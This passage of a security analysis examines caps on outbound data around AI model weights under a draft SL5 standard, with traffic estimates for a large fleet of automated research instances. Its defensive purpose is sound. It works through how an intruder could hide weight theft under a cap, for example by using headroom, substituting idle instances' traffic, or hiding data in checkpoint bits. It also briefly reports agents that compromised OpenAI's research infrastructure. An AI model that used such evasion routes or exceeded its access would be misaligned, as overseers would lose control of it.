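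Configuration mistakes can expose more data than a thief could slowly take out under a cap. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, more than seven times the size of a 5 TB model. Building the limit into hardware prevents someone from later setting it wrong, but staff can still connect a new rack of servers on the wrong side of the limiter.

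Extra copies of the weights with weaker protection are just as dangerous. RAND's specialists estimated that attackers in the top two classes would have a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting such copies at an average technology company with only basic security. A developer following the draft standard should have far fewer extra copies, but the cap on outbound data protects only the copies inside the enclave.

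Outbound controls need continued testing. At SL4, RAND recommends running software inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact the outside, and having a team look for less obvious routes. The draft SL5 standard also requires exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. A useful test would also send dummy data through the approved connection as fast as possible and check that the limiter cuts it off at the right point.

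Developers can tolerate some very slow leaks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates that a channel of 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years to leak a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Leaking a 5 TB model would take about 250 years, or 36 with sevenfold compression. Searching for forgotten cables therefore matters much more than eliminating every faint signal, at least for protecting large weights.

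### The missing threshold

Under the draft, each developer should calibrate its daily limit on bytes leaving an enclave to the size of the model and the expected attackers. The draft sets no specific threshold and lists this as an open question. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the document on 4 June 2026 but left it at version 0.1, and the threshold was still on its *Open Questions* page.

A single number would not suit every model, because a cap that protects 5 TB of weights for two years would protect 500 GB for only ten weeks. But the draft could have given a formula, or a minimum time that a theft must take. Without either, two developers could both install hardware limiters and claim to follow the rule, even if one's cap was a hundred times the other's. RAND's 5 percent a year, applied to the compressed size of the weights, would be a sensible starting point. A theft would then take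 20 years if the compression estimate was right, and two years if the thief compressed the file ten times better than expected. For a 5 TB model and sevenfold compression, the cap would be about 98 MB a day.

Other open questions affect the cap. The Task Force has not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It doubts that anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices. It also does not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Vetting matters a great deal for a design that sends complete copies of the weights out on disks.

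### Who could meet the standard, and when

A company could not sell access to a model directly from an SL5 Network, because the network has no outside connections. It could run a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, but a thief would steal that copy instead. The standard therefore suits models a developer keeps for its own use, such as the "Model 2" Anthropic described in August 2026. A developer that relies on selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or wait for hardware like RAND's sealed modules.

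The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The chips may be the slowest part, because their makers have to include the security features before manufacturing begins. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of the protection that SL5 requires, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

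RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can already build SL5 data centres for running finished models, using data diodes and other proven technology. These data centres have fixed software and limited connections, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company whose AI researchers change their methods every day would find them very restrictive.

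Most developers are probably far from meeting SL5. Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even RAND's second level forbids. Assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic below the third level, and Anthropic's prototype isolated environments lack the physical protections that SL5 would require.

Official guidance is also less demanding so far. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, offers basic recommendations. A passage quoted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, calls for monitoring input and output tokens and "sometimes physical air-gapping".

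Developers can cap outbound data before they implement the rest of the standard. Slow links, byte counters and data diodes don't require new AI chips, and a company could install them around an internally used model long before it had shielded buildings or a full vetting programme.

An early start also matters because the full standard may come too late to protect the models it is meant for. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself. If either forecast is right, developers could have such models before they have an SL5 facility to house them.

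## A fleet of 100,000 research instances: the traffic calculation

The draft Security Level 5 standard puts a cap on outbound data from a developer's automated researchers but does not specify the number. A hypothetical example gives a rough idea of what it could be. Suppose a developer has 5 TB of weights and runs 100,000 instances of the model on research, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Together they write 5 million tokens a second, or 432 billion a day.

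### How large a fleet this is

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. That is 24.8 hours of agent time, or about one instance running day and night for each researcher. At that rate, keeping 100,000 instances busy would take about 97,000 researchers.

But use is growing fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. By June, the heaviest 1 percent of the company's users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several simultaneous agents.

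Output can also be estimated from spending. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions over roughly eight months in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At list prices, output tokens made up 11 percent of the cost, and the rest was for text the models read. The highest daily spending by an AI researcher reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is $23,000. With the same split and GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that would buy about 52 million output tokens, equal to the daily output of 12 instances in the example.

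Existing hardware could run a fleet this size. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's models already generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, which is 44 times the output of this fleet. Epoch AI also estimated that, on software tasks GPT-5 could manage, it needed 0.8 million to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. By that speculative measure, 100,000 instances would do the work of 54,000 to 540,000 people.

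### The basic calculation

At four bytes per token, 432 billion tokens take up 1.73 TB. If all of that has to leave every day, the cap must be at least 1.73 TB a day. A thief who used all of a 1.73 TB cap could copy out the 5 TB file in 2.9 days.

If 90 percent of the tokens are reasoning that the developer keeps inside the boundary, 173 GB a day leaves. Losslessly compressing the remaining text to 1.5 bits per token reduces that to 8.1 GB a day. The thief can also compress the weights, and the table includes the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika thought possible.

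The last two columns add headroom by setting the cap at three times average traffic.

| What leaves the boundary | Data per day | Cap equal to traffic: time for 5 TB | Same, thief compresses 16 times | Cap at 3 times traffic: time for 5 TB | Same, thief compresses 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output, as plain text | 1,728 GB | 2.9 days | 4 hours | 23 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Output without reasoning, as plain text | 173 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days | 9.6 days | 14 hours |
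| Output without reasoning, at 1.5 bits per token | 8.1 GB | 617 days | 39 days | 206 days | 13 days |

So stealing the weights from the same fleet could take from an hour and a half to most of two years. With a factor of 7, which is more realistic for 8-bit weights, the last row becomes 88 days without headroom and 29 days with it. Both are shorter than the 122 days of the median espionage case.

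### How the assumptions compare with real traffic

Fifty tokens a second is a reasonable estimate for a model while it is generating text. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, including the wait before the first token. But agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, the programs they run to test code or search files. Generating text took only 41 percent of the time between a request and its final answer. Dividing total output by total response time gives about 19 tokens a second.

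Agents that work with people are slower still. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in records from commercial services often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps. An automated researcher would not have to wait for a person to reply, but it might wait a day for a training run to finish. Fifty tokens a second without a pause is therefore close to an upper limit at present speeds, though faster chips would raise it.

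The assumption about reasoning errs in the other direction. Codex wrote 90.1 million tokens in these sessions, of which 36.8 million, or 41 percent, were reasoning. (Claude's records do not separate reasoning from other output.) The other 59 percent was commands, code and messages to the user, all of which would count against a cap if the tools ran outside the boundary.

Keeping the reasoning inside would also require changing how these products work. Zhu and colleagues found the reasoning, encrypted, in the session logs that the agents keep for their users, so it currently leaves the servers. Encrypted text doesn't compress, and an inspector without the key can't tell it from encrypted weights. A developer with a tight cap should store the reasoning on its own servers and send out at most a short reference number.

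The figure of 1.5 bits per token is the best supported of the three. Rinberg and colleagues' method averaged about 1.5 bits on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations. Results ranged by topic from 0.6 bits for creative writing to 2.0 for general chat, with code at just under 1.5. Shell commands may compress differently from chat. Edits to existing files should compress well, because the machine outside already has the file and can give it to the small model that predicts the text.

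The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 8.1 GB a day and a cap equal to traffic.

| Assumption changed | Data per day | Time for 5 TB | Thief compresses 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 GB | 617 days | 39 days |
| 19 tokens a second instead of 50 | 3.0 GB | 1,650 days | 103 days |
| 2 bits per token instead of 1.5 | 10.8 GB | 463 days | 29 days |
| 41 percent reasoning instead of 90 | 48 GB | 104 days | 6.5 days |
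| 19 tokens a second and 41 percent reasoning | 18 GB | 280 days | 17 days |

The share of the output that leaves the boundary matters most because it could be 59 percent or a small fraction of 1 percent, depending on which machines the developer puts inside. Lossless compression makes a bigger difference in the first table, a factor of 21, but researchers have measured it and it varies by perhaps a third either way.

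### What counts as leaving

A message between two instances inside the same boundary doesn't count toward the cap unless it passes through a chat server or code repository outside. Suppose 5 percent of the fleet's tokens are messages between instances. If they were routed through an outside server, they would use 4 GB a day even after compression, about half of the 8.1 GB in the example. The developer should keep the instances' message board, shared notes and code repository inside the boundary.

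Commands and code sent to outside machines also count as outbound data. This applies to the design of Thiergart and colleagues, where experiments run outside the weight enclave. If the developer moved those machines inside, only reports to people would have to leave.

The table compares three arrangements for the same fleet at 50 tokens a second, with text at 1.5 bits per token and a cap equal to traffic. The reports in the second row are an assumption. The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a person thinks about 240,000 tokens per working day as a generous limit on how much each of 1,000 staff could read.

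| Arrangement | Tokens leaving per day | Data per day | Time for 5 TB | Thief compresses 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model servers are inside; 59 percent of output leaves | 256 billion | 48 GB | 104 days | 6.5 days |
| Experiments are inside; each instance sends out a 1,000-token report every hour | 2.4 billion | 0.45 GB | 30 years | 1.9 years |
| Experiments are inside; only as much text leaves as 1,000 people can read | 240 million | 45 MB | 304 years | 19 years |

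In the third arrangement, the traffic depends on the number of staff, not the number of instances. The developer could double the fleet without raising the cap, because its staff could not read any more than before. This is the strongest reason to think that a very large research fleet can operate under a very low cap, at least for text. Datasets and other large files are a separate problem.

A wider boundary has drawbacks. It puts machines that run untested code on the same side of the limiter as the weights, and it gives engineers many more cables and accounts to check for ways around the limiter. It can also discourage people from using the protected model. In August 2026, after finding early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power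 fell by 59 percent in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. A developer that tightens its boundary should expect some work to move to models with less protection, although OpenAI's restrictions were not an egress cap.

### An estimate from 20 researchers

Roy Rinberg, who led the output compression study, made one of the few public estimates of research traffic. He added up rough figures from about 20 colleagues in AI safety and found that their agents and API calls sent about 5 GB a week and received about 20 times as much.

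"Sent" here means sent by the model. Rinberg used the 5 GB as the data leaving the servers that run a model, and the ratio only makes sense when measured at those servers. Agents feed a model long files and conversations and get short replies, so a researcher's laptop would send far more data than it receives. The roughly 100 GB a week entering the servers would not count against a cap on outbound data.

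Five gigabytes a week is 36 MB a day for each researcher, about as much plain text as two of the example's instances would write. A thousand such researchers would draw 36 GB a day from the servers. If it were all plain text that the developer could compress to 1.5 bits per token, the total would be 1.7 GB.

The 5 GB estimate may include more than text, however. The 43 developers in the TraceLab study produced only about 0.75 GB of output in eight months, including reasoning. Rinberg's colleagues may have run large automated tests through the API, which can generate far more text than a person's coding sessions. Some of the 5 GB may also be formatting that services add to each piece of text when they send it.

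### Small messages and acknowledgements

Such wrapping matters much more under a tight cap. In the TraceLab sessions, an agent wrote an average of 523 tokens before it stopped to call a tool or finish. The example fleet would go through about 826 million of these steps a day. If a tenth of each step leaves in its own packet at 1.5 bits per token, the content is about 10 bytes, and the addressing data on an ordinary internet packet is at least 40. The addressing data would add 33 GB a day to 8.1 GB of text, and stealing the uncompressed file would take 122 days instead of 617.

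Greenblatt's suggestion of putting many messages into one packet removes most of this overhead. With 100,000 instances, about 950 messages are ready to send every tenth of a second, and nobody will notice a delay that short. Each message then needs only a label of about three bytes to show which instance sent it and where it ends, so the overhead falls to about 3 GB a day.

Incoming data adds to the outflow because the receiving computers send back roughly one acknowledgement for every two packets. Judging by the TraceLab figures, perhaps three tokens of new text would enter for every token the fleet wrote, or about 5 TB a day. The acknowledgements would come to around 70 GB a day, nearly nine times the size of the compressed text. An intruder could also alter them to carry stolen data. One-way links avoid the problem, but the sender then has to add redundant data so that the receiver can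 repair errors without requesting a resend.

### Peaks and the token bucket

Threefold headroom covers peaks that last a few hours, but it lets a thief send data out three times as fast all year. A byte counter that lets unused allowance build up, like the hardware limiter described earlier, can cover those peaks while letting a thief take much less data. Engineers call this method a token bucket, where a "token" is permission to send one byte, not a token of model output.

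If permissions drip into the bucket at a rate R and it holds at most B bytes, then in any period of length t no more than

**B + R × t**

bytes can leave. A thief who starts with a full bucket and uses everything therefore needs (S/c − B) / R to take the weights, where S is the size of the file and c is the thief's compression factor.

Suppose the fleet normally sends 8.1 GB a day and the developer sets the drip rate R at 10 GB a day and the bucket size B at 5 GB. If traffic runs at three times its normal rate for six hours, the fleet sends 6.1 GB. The drip supplies 2.5 GB of that and the bucket supplies the other 3.6 GB, so no traffic is delayed. At that rate, the bucket would take more than eight hours to empty. The bucket lets a thief take an extra 5 GB once, which is a thousandth of the file. Stealing the whole file would take about 500 days, or 31 days with 16-fold compression. Under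 a constant cap of three times normal traffic, it would take 206 days, or 13 days with the same compression.

The fleet's size also helps keep traffic steady. One instance's output is very uneven, since most steps are short and a few run to thousands of tokens. But with more than 9,000 steps finishing every second, the differences largely cancel, and the total should vary by only a few percent from one second to the next. Large peaks need a common cause. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When a service like that comes back, thousands of waiting instances may all send their commands at once, and a bucket suits this kind of peak well.

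It does not help with steady growth. If the fleet's traffic rose as fast as the median OpenAI researcher's output did, it would triple in about two months and use up even threefold headroom. The developer would then have to raise the cap, send out less data or stop adding instances. Raising the cap is the easiest option and the one an intruder would want, so it should require approval from people who are not responsible for keeping the fleet busy.

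### How much of the cap a hidden thief can use

All the times so far assume that the thief uses the entire cap. That would stop the fleet from working, and researchers would ask why within minutes.

A more careful thief leaves the fleet's traffic alone and uses only the headroom under the cap. If the cap is three times normal traffic, using all the headroom triples the daily total, which anyone checking it would easily notice. To avoid being noticed, the thief has to keep the total within its normal variation. The table assumes normal traffic of 8.1 GB a day and, in the last row, that staff would not notice an extra 5 percent.

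| What the thief does | Data stolen per day | Time for 5 TB | Thief compresses 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all of a threefold cap | 24.3 GB | 206 days | 13 days |
| Fills only the headroom under a threefold cap | 16.2 GB | 309 days | 19 days |
| Fills only the spare flow under a token bucket of 10 GB a day | 1.9 GB | 7.2 years | 164 days |
| Adds 5 percent to normal traffic | 0.4 GB | 34 years | 2.1 years |

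The token bucket looks much better here than in the earlier comparison because it leaves little spare flow. A thief who compresses the weights by a factor of 16 needs 164 days to extract them without disturbing the fleet. That is longer than the median espionage case but well short of the BRICKSTORM intruders' average of 393 days.

The 5 percent is a guess, and a fleet whose traffic grows by half every month would hide much more. Staff can detect theft more reliably by comparing outbound data with the number of tokens the instances wrote. If outbound data rises but the token count doesn't, something other than the fleet's text is leaving. The token counts have to come from machines the thief doesn't control.

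A thief who controls the servers could also replace honest traffic instead of adding to it. If 10,000 of the instances stopped working and the thief used their share of the traffic, 0.81 GB of stolen data would leave each day without changing the total. Sending out the whole compressed file would take 386 days. A developer who pays for the chips ought to notice a tenth of the fleet producing nothing useful for that long. Recomputing a sample of the outputs would expose the substitution much sooner.

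### Several capped sites

A developer may well spread the fleet over several data centres, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. This doesn't weaken the protection if each cap shrinks in proportion to the site's share of the fleet. Five sites with 20,000 instances each would need 1.62 GB a day per site, or 8.1 GB in total. A thief with access to all five sites would still need 617 days to extract the uncompressed file, and a thief with access to only one would need more than eight years.

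Backup capacity raises the total cap, because developers like each site to be able to take over when another fails. If all five sites have a cap large enough for the whole fleet, the total rises to 40.5 GB a day, and a thief with access to every site needs 123 days, or under eight with 16-fold compression. If developers instead plan for the loss of only one site at a time, each of the remaining four has to carry a quarter of the traffic, so every site gets a cap of about 2 GB a day. The total falls to 10.1 GB a day, and the theft takes 494 days, or 31 with compression.

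Splitting the fleet also makes some messages between instances count as outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between weight enclaves, so a message from one enclave to another has to pass through the sending enclave's limiter. With five equal sites and recipients chosen at random, four in five messages would cross between sites. If messages between instances make up 5 percent of all output, that adds 3.2 GB a day to the 8.1 GB. The developer can avoid most of this extra traffic by keeping instances that work on the same project at the same site.

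## Research work that moves more data than a cap allows, and secrets small enough to pass

Compressed text from 100,000 research instances fits under a cap of about 10 GB a day, but researchers also move models, recordings of what happens inside them, and training data. Stealing 5 TB of weights under that cap would take 500 days, and the cap slows these research transfers just as much. The table shows how long each transfer would take if it used the whole cap.

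| Transfer | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter | 70 GB | 7 days |
| One layer's internal activations for a billion tokens | 33 TB | 9 years |
| 1.1 trillion tokens of generated training text, at 1.4 bits each | 193 GB | 19 days |
| All the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model, sent to another data centre after one training step | 2.2 TB | 222 days |

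### Checkpoints of smaller models

A team with a new training method usually tries it on a smaller model first, and may want to send the checkpoint to colleagues elsewhere. A seven-day transfer may be tolerable for a finished model, but not for checkpoints saved every few hours. Continuing the training at another site also requires the optimiser's records, typically a high-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages. At four bytes per value, these total 840 GB and would take 84 days to send.

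The simplest answer is to test the checkpoint inside the boundary and send out the scores, which fill a few kilobytes. The developer then has to buy enough chips to run the tests there and can't borrow idle ones from elsewhere. If the model has to leave, staff can carry it on an encrypted disk, as the draft Security Level 5 standard allows for large transfers. That takes hours instead of a week, but adds the risks of moving weights by hand.

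Exempting a small model's weights from the cap is risky because a stolen piece of the large model looks similar. Staff can load the file to check that it works, but a working file can still carry stolen data. Many models work almost as well at 4 bits per weight as at 8, so an intruder could overwrite the four least significant bits of every weight and hide 35 GB of stolen data in a 70 GB, 8-bit checkpoint. Rounding the weights to 4 bits on a trusted machine before export removes the bits that could hold stolen data and halves the transfer time.

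### Activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it processes text. Researchers who study how models work record them in bulk. A layer that passes on 16,384 values of two bytes each produces 32,768 bytes of activations per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. For a billion tokens, that layer produces about 33 TB.

That is for one layer. The open model Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) passes on half as many values from each layer but has 80 layers. Recording the values from every layer for a billion tokens would produce 1.3 million GB, which would take 359 years to send under the cap.

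Researchers therefore have to analyse activations inside the boundary. They often want only a small tool trained on those activations, such as a probe, which detects whether the model is representing a particular idea. A simple probe for a 16,384-value layer takes up 33 KB. Instead of storing all the activations, the developer can keep the 4 GB of text and recompute them when someone needs them. The main drawback is delay, since under the draft standard researchers can run only approved code next to the weights.

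The cap would let out one layer's activations for about 305,000 tokens a day, which is enough to examine examples by hand. Making an exception for the full 33 TB would be a serious mistake, because the export would be more than six times the size of the weights, and activations look enough like random numbers that hidden data would be hard to spot.

### Training data that the strong model writes

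Developers use strong models to write training text for other models. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and fine-tuned it on another 14.8 billion. If a strong model behind the cap had written all of this text, sending the 1.1 trillion tokens would take 440 days as plain text, or 19 days with the lossless compression described earlier. Sending the fine-tuning tokens would take six days as plain text, or about six hours compressed.

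This is the easiest of the four transfers to allow, because a verifier can recompute text that a model wrote. The inference verification study found a limit of 0.085 hidden bits per token, at which 1.1 trillion tokens could carry at most 12 GB of stolen weights. Without the check, an intruder could replace the entire 193 GB dataset with weight data, which is more than a quarter of a 5 TB model compressed sevenfold. The verifier would need enough computing power to process the whole dataset again. The developer could avoid the transfer by training the second model inside the boundary, if it has enough chips there.

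A cap also does little to stop a thief from training a copy on the model's answers. A cap of 10 GB a day can let out 57 billion compressed tokens daily, nearly four times as many as in Covenant-72B's fine-tuning set.

### Reinforcement learning across data centres

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the model's weights based on the results. Many developers run the attempts and the training on separate machines, sometimes in different data centres. After each adjustment, the developer needs to send the new weights to the machines running the attempts.

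Sending all the weights isn't feasible under a cap. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a full copy of a 2,215 GB test model with about a trillion parameters took 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon cloud regions. But most of that data is redundant, because each training step changes the weights so slightly that most changes disappear when the computer rounds the weights to 16 bits. In six open models, only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the stored values changed per step, so a developer can send just those values and their positions.

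Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) projected in *SparseRL-Sync* that this would cut an update for a 671-billion-parameter model from 1,342 GB to about 31 GB, before further compression. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a similar method to train a one-trillion-parameter model with machines in the United States and Europe. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of each update as "a handful of gigabytes".

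Whether this fits under a cap depends on how often the developer sends updates. Jiang and colleagues cite a training run for the similarly sized Kimi K2 in which the attempts took 12,202 seconds per step, or 87 percent of the step's time, which works out to about six steps a day. If the developer sends a 5 GB update after each step, the total is about 31 GB a day, three times the cap.

Sending updates less often could bring the total under 10 GB. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that over 98 percent of weight values were unchanged after eight steps, compared with about 99 percent after one. An update covering eight steps is therefore only about twice the size of an update covering one. At six steps a day, sending one update every eight steps would average roughly 8 GB a day. The attempts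 would then come from a model up to eight steps out of date, which is within the range Miahi and Belilovsky cite as acceptable. They measured this on models of up to seven billion parameters, so it needs testing on larger ones.

Lower precision also shrinks the updates. In a run with a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that 0.61 percent of values changed per step at 16 bits, compared with 0.066 percent at 8 bits. If the 8-bit rate held for a model with five trillion parameters, each update would be about 10 GB, so the cap would allow one a day.

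Routing also affects how much data is sent. Jiang and colleagues tested two methods of sending model updates. One sent a separate copy to every receiving machine, so with eight machines, a 5.9 GB update for a 120-billion-parameter model became 47 GB of traffic. The other sent one copy, which the receiving machines passed on to each other.

Even if the updates fit, the arrangement weakens security. The second site needs a full copy of the model to apply them to, so the developer has to deliver one by disk and protect both sites equally well. A verifier can't check an update the way it checks text, and would have to repeat the training step. A thief who has an old copy of the weights and records every update since then can also bring that copy up to date, which makes outdated models worth stealing.

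### Pretraining across data centres

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, is harder to split across sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites have to combine their updates, normally after every step. Low-communication methods let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes.

In simulation, Google DeepMind's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, reduced the bandwidth needed across eight data centres from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). That is still 9 TB a day, about 900 times the cap, and a thief with that connection could take 5 TB in 13 hours. Lower precision would save little more, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that 4-bit changes worked as well as 16-bit ones but 2-bit changes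 did unacceptable damage.

The Covenant-72B run compressed its exchanges much further. Each participant trained for 30 steps, kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, and rounded those to 2 bits. This made each exchange over 146 times smaller, at about 2 GB per participant. Each participant saved the changes it left out and added them to the next round.

The cap would allow five such exchanges a day. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the run had up to 20 participants and used about eight million tokens per step. At that rate, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would require about 4,600 exchanges, or two and a half years under the cap. For a model with five trillion parameters, each exchange would be 137 GB and take two weeks.

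| What crosses the boundary | Parameters | Data per update | Updates a 10 GB daily cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for reinforcement learning (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 7 billion | 0.14 GB | 71 a day |
| New weights, with 3 to 5 percent of values changed (Jiang and colleagues) | 120 billion | 5.8 to 9.4 GB | 1 a day |
| New weights, projected (Hu and colleagues) | 671 billion | 31 GB | 1 every three days |
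| New weights (*Composer 2 Technical Report*) | 1 trillion | About 5 GB | 2 a day |
| Changes exchanged between training sites in reinforcement learning (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 7 billion | 1.8 GB | 5 a day |
| Changes exchanged between training sites in pretraining (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion | 2 GB | 5 a day |

A developer with a tight cap should therefore pretrain a frontier model at one site, which requires enough chips and electricity there. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which couriers could carry the changes between sites on disks once a day. A 137 GB exchange would fit easily on one disk, but a day is much longer than the four and a half minutes or so that participants computed between exchanges in an 8-billion-parameter run with the Covenant-72B method.

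### Why frequent exceptions undo the guarantee

How long a theft takes depends on all the data that leaves, including approved transfers. If the developer keeps its 10 GB cap but occasionally lets out a 70 GB checkpoint, a thief who manages to fill both with stolen data gets an extra 70 GB out with each checkpoint.

| Exceptions of 70 GB | Average total per day | Time for 5 TB | If the thief compresses 7 times |
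|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GB | 500 days | 71 days |
| One a month | 12 GB | 405 days | 58 days |
| One a week | 20 GB | 250 days | 36 days |
| One a day | 80 GB | 63 days | 9 days |

An exception to the cap does modest harm if it happens once a month, but weekly exceptions double the effective cap. The developer should then calculate its protection from 20 GB a day, even if the limiter is set lower.

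An exception to the cap should grant a number of bytes to one named transfer, and the limiter should keep counting bytes throughout. Suspending the limit for a fixed time is much worse. A 10-gigabit connection can carry 4.5 TB in one hour, and a thief who has already compressed the weights sevenfold needs less than ten minutes to send them.

Frequent exceptions also make theft harder to notice. If large transfers leave every week, staff stop asking about them, and an intruder with a researcher's account can copy the wording of last week's request. Moving the work inside the boundary or openly raising the cap is a better way to meet a recurring need. For developers facing the most capable states, RAND advises that strict operational limits be "not open to exceptions".

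### Secrets small enough to pass

A cap that blocks legitimate research traffic can still let small secrets through. At 10 GB a day, a 50,000-line training program, perhaps 2 MB, could be sent out in 17 seconds, and a page explaining the idea behind it in a fraction of a second. Research instances have to exchange this kind of material to be useful, and their reports to staff also contain it.

RAND's 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights covers techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned a year's worth of such improvements could do about three times as much with the same chips.

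RAND observes that these insights have no natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. They also exist in many places, including code, documents, chat messages, screens and people's memories, so a developer can't confine them to a few servers as it can with weights.

The RAND report lists 44 ways to steal insights. It draws on a 2025 workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists, who worried most about people: employees who say too much at a conference, former employees, and recruits working for a rival. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. None of these routes needs much bandwidth. The specialists' views are expert judgements rather than measured rates of theft.

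RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to what their work requires. Its five levels of protection build on one another, like its levels for weights:

- Level 1 adds a few basic measures, such as software that detects attacks on important computers.
- Level 2 adds informal need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices and proper exit procedures for departing staff.
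- Level 3 adds formal compartments, a ban on personal devices for research, and monitoring for unusual behaviour by insiders.
- Level 4 separates compartments cryptographically, shields rooms against radio and sound leaks, bans AI coding assistants that run elsewhere, and plants false information to help trace leaks.
- Level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, forbids remote work on the protected insights and restricts travel. It may require staff to live on site.

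The first two levels cost little, but the top two would change how a company works, and the specialists disagreed about whether that was worth it. People from traditional cybersecurity questioned expensive physical measures such as soundproofing, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

Compartments are awkward for a large research fleet, because instances that share results can build on each other's work. But an intruder who controls one instance with access to everything can read everything. RAND also warns that, even without an intruder, an internal AI tool with broad access to a company's code could reveal secrets to employees who should not see them. A developer can limit both risks by starting each instance with only the documents its task requires and deleting its working memory afterwards, which it can't do with a human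 researcher. Some instances will then repeat others' work.

RAND accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its insights. Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state or a large rival may have all three, and could use the method in every model it trains afterwards.
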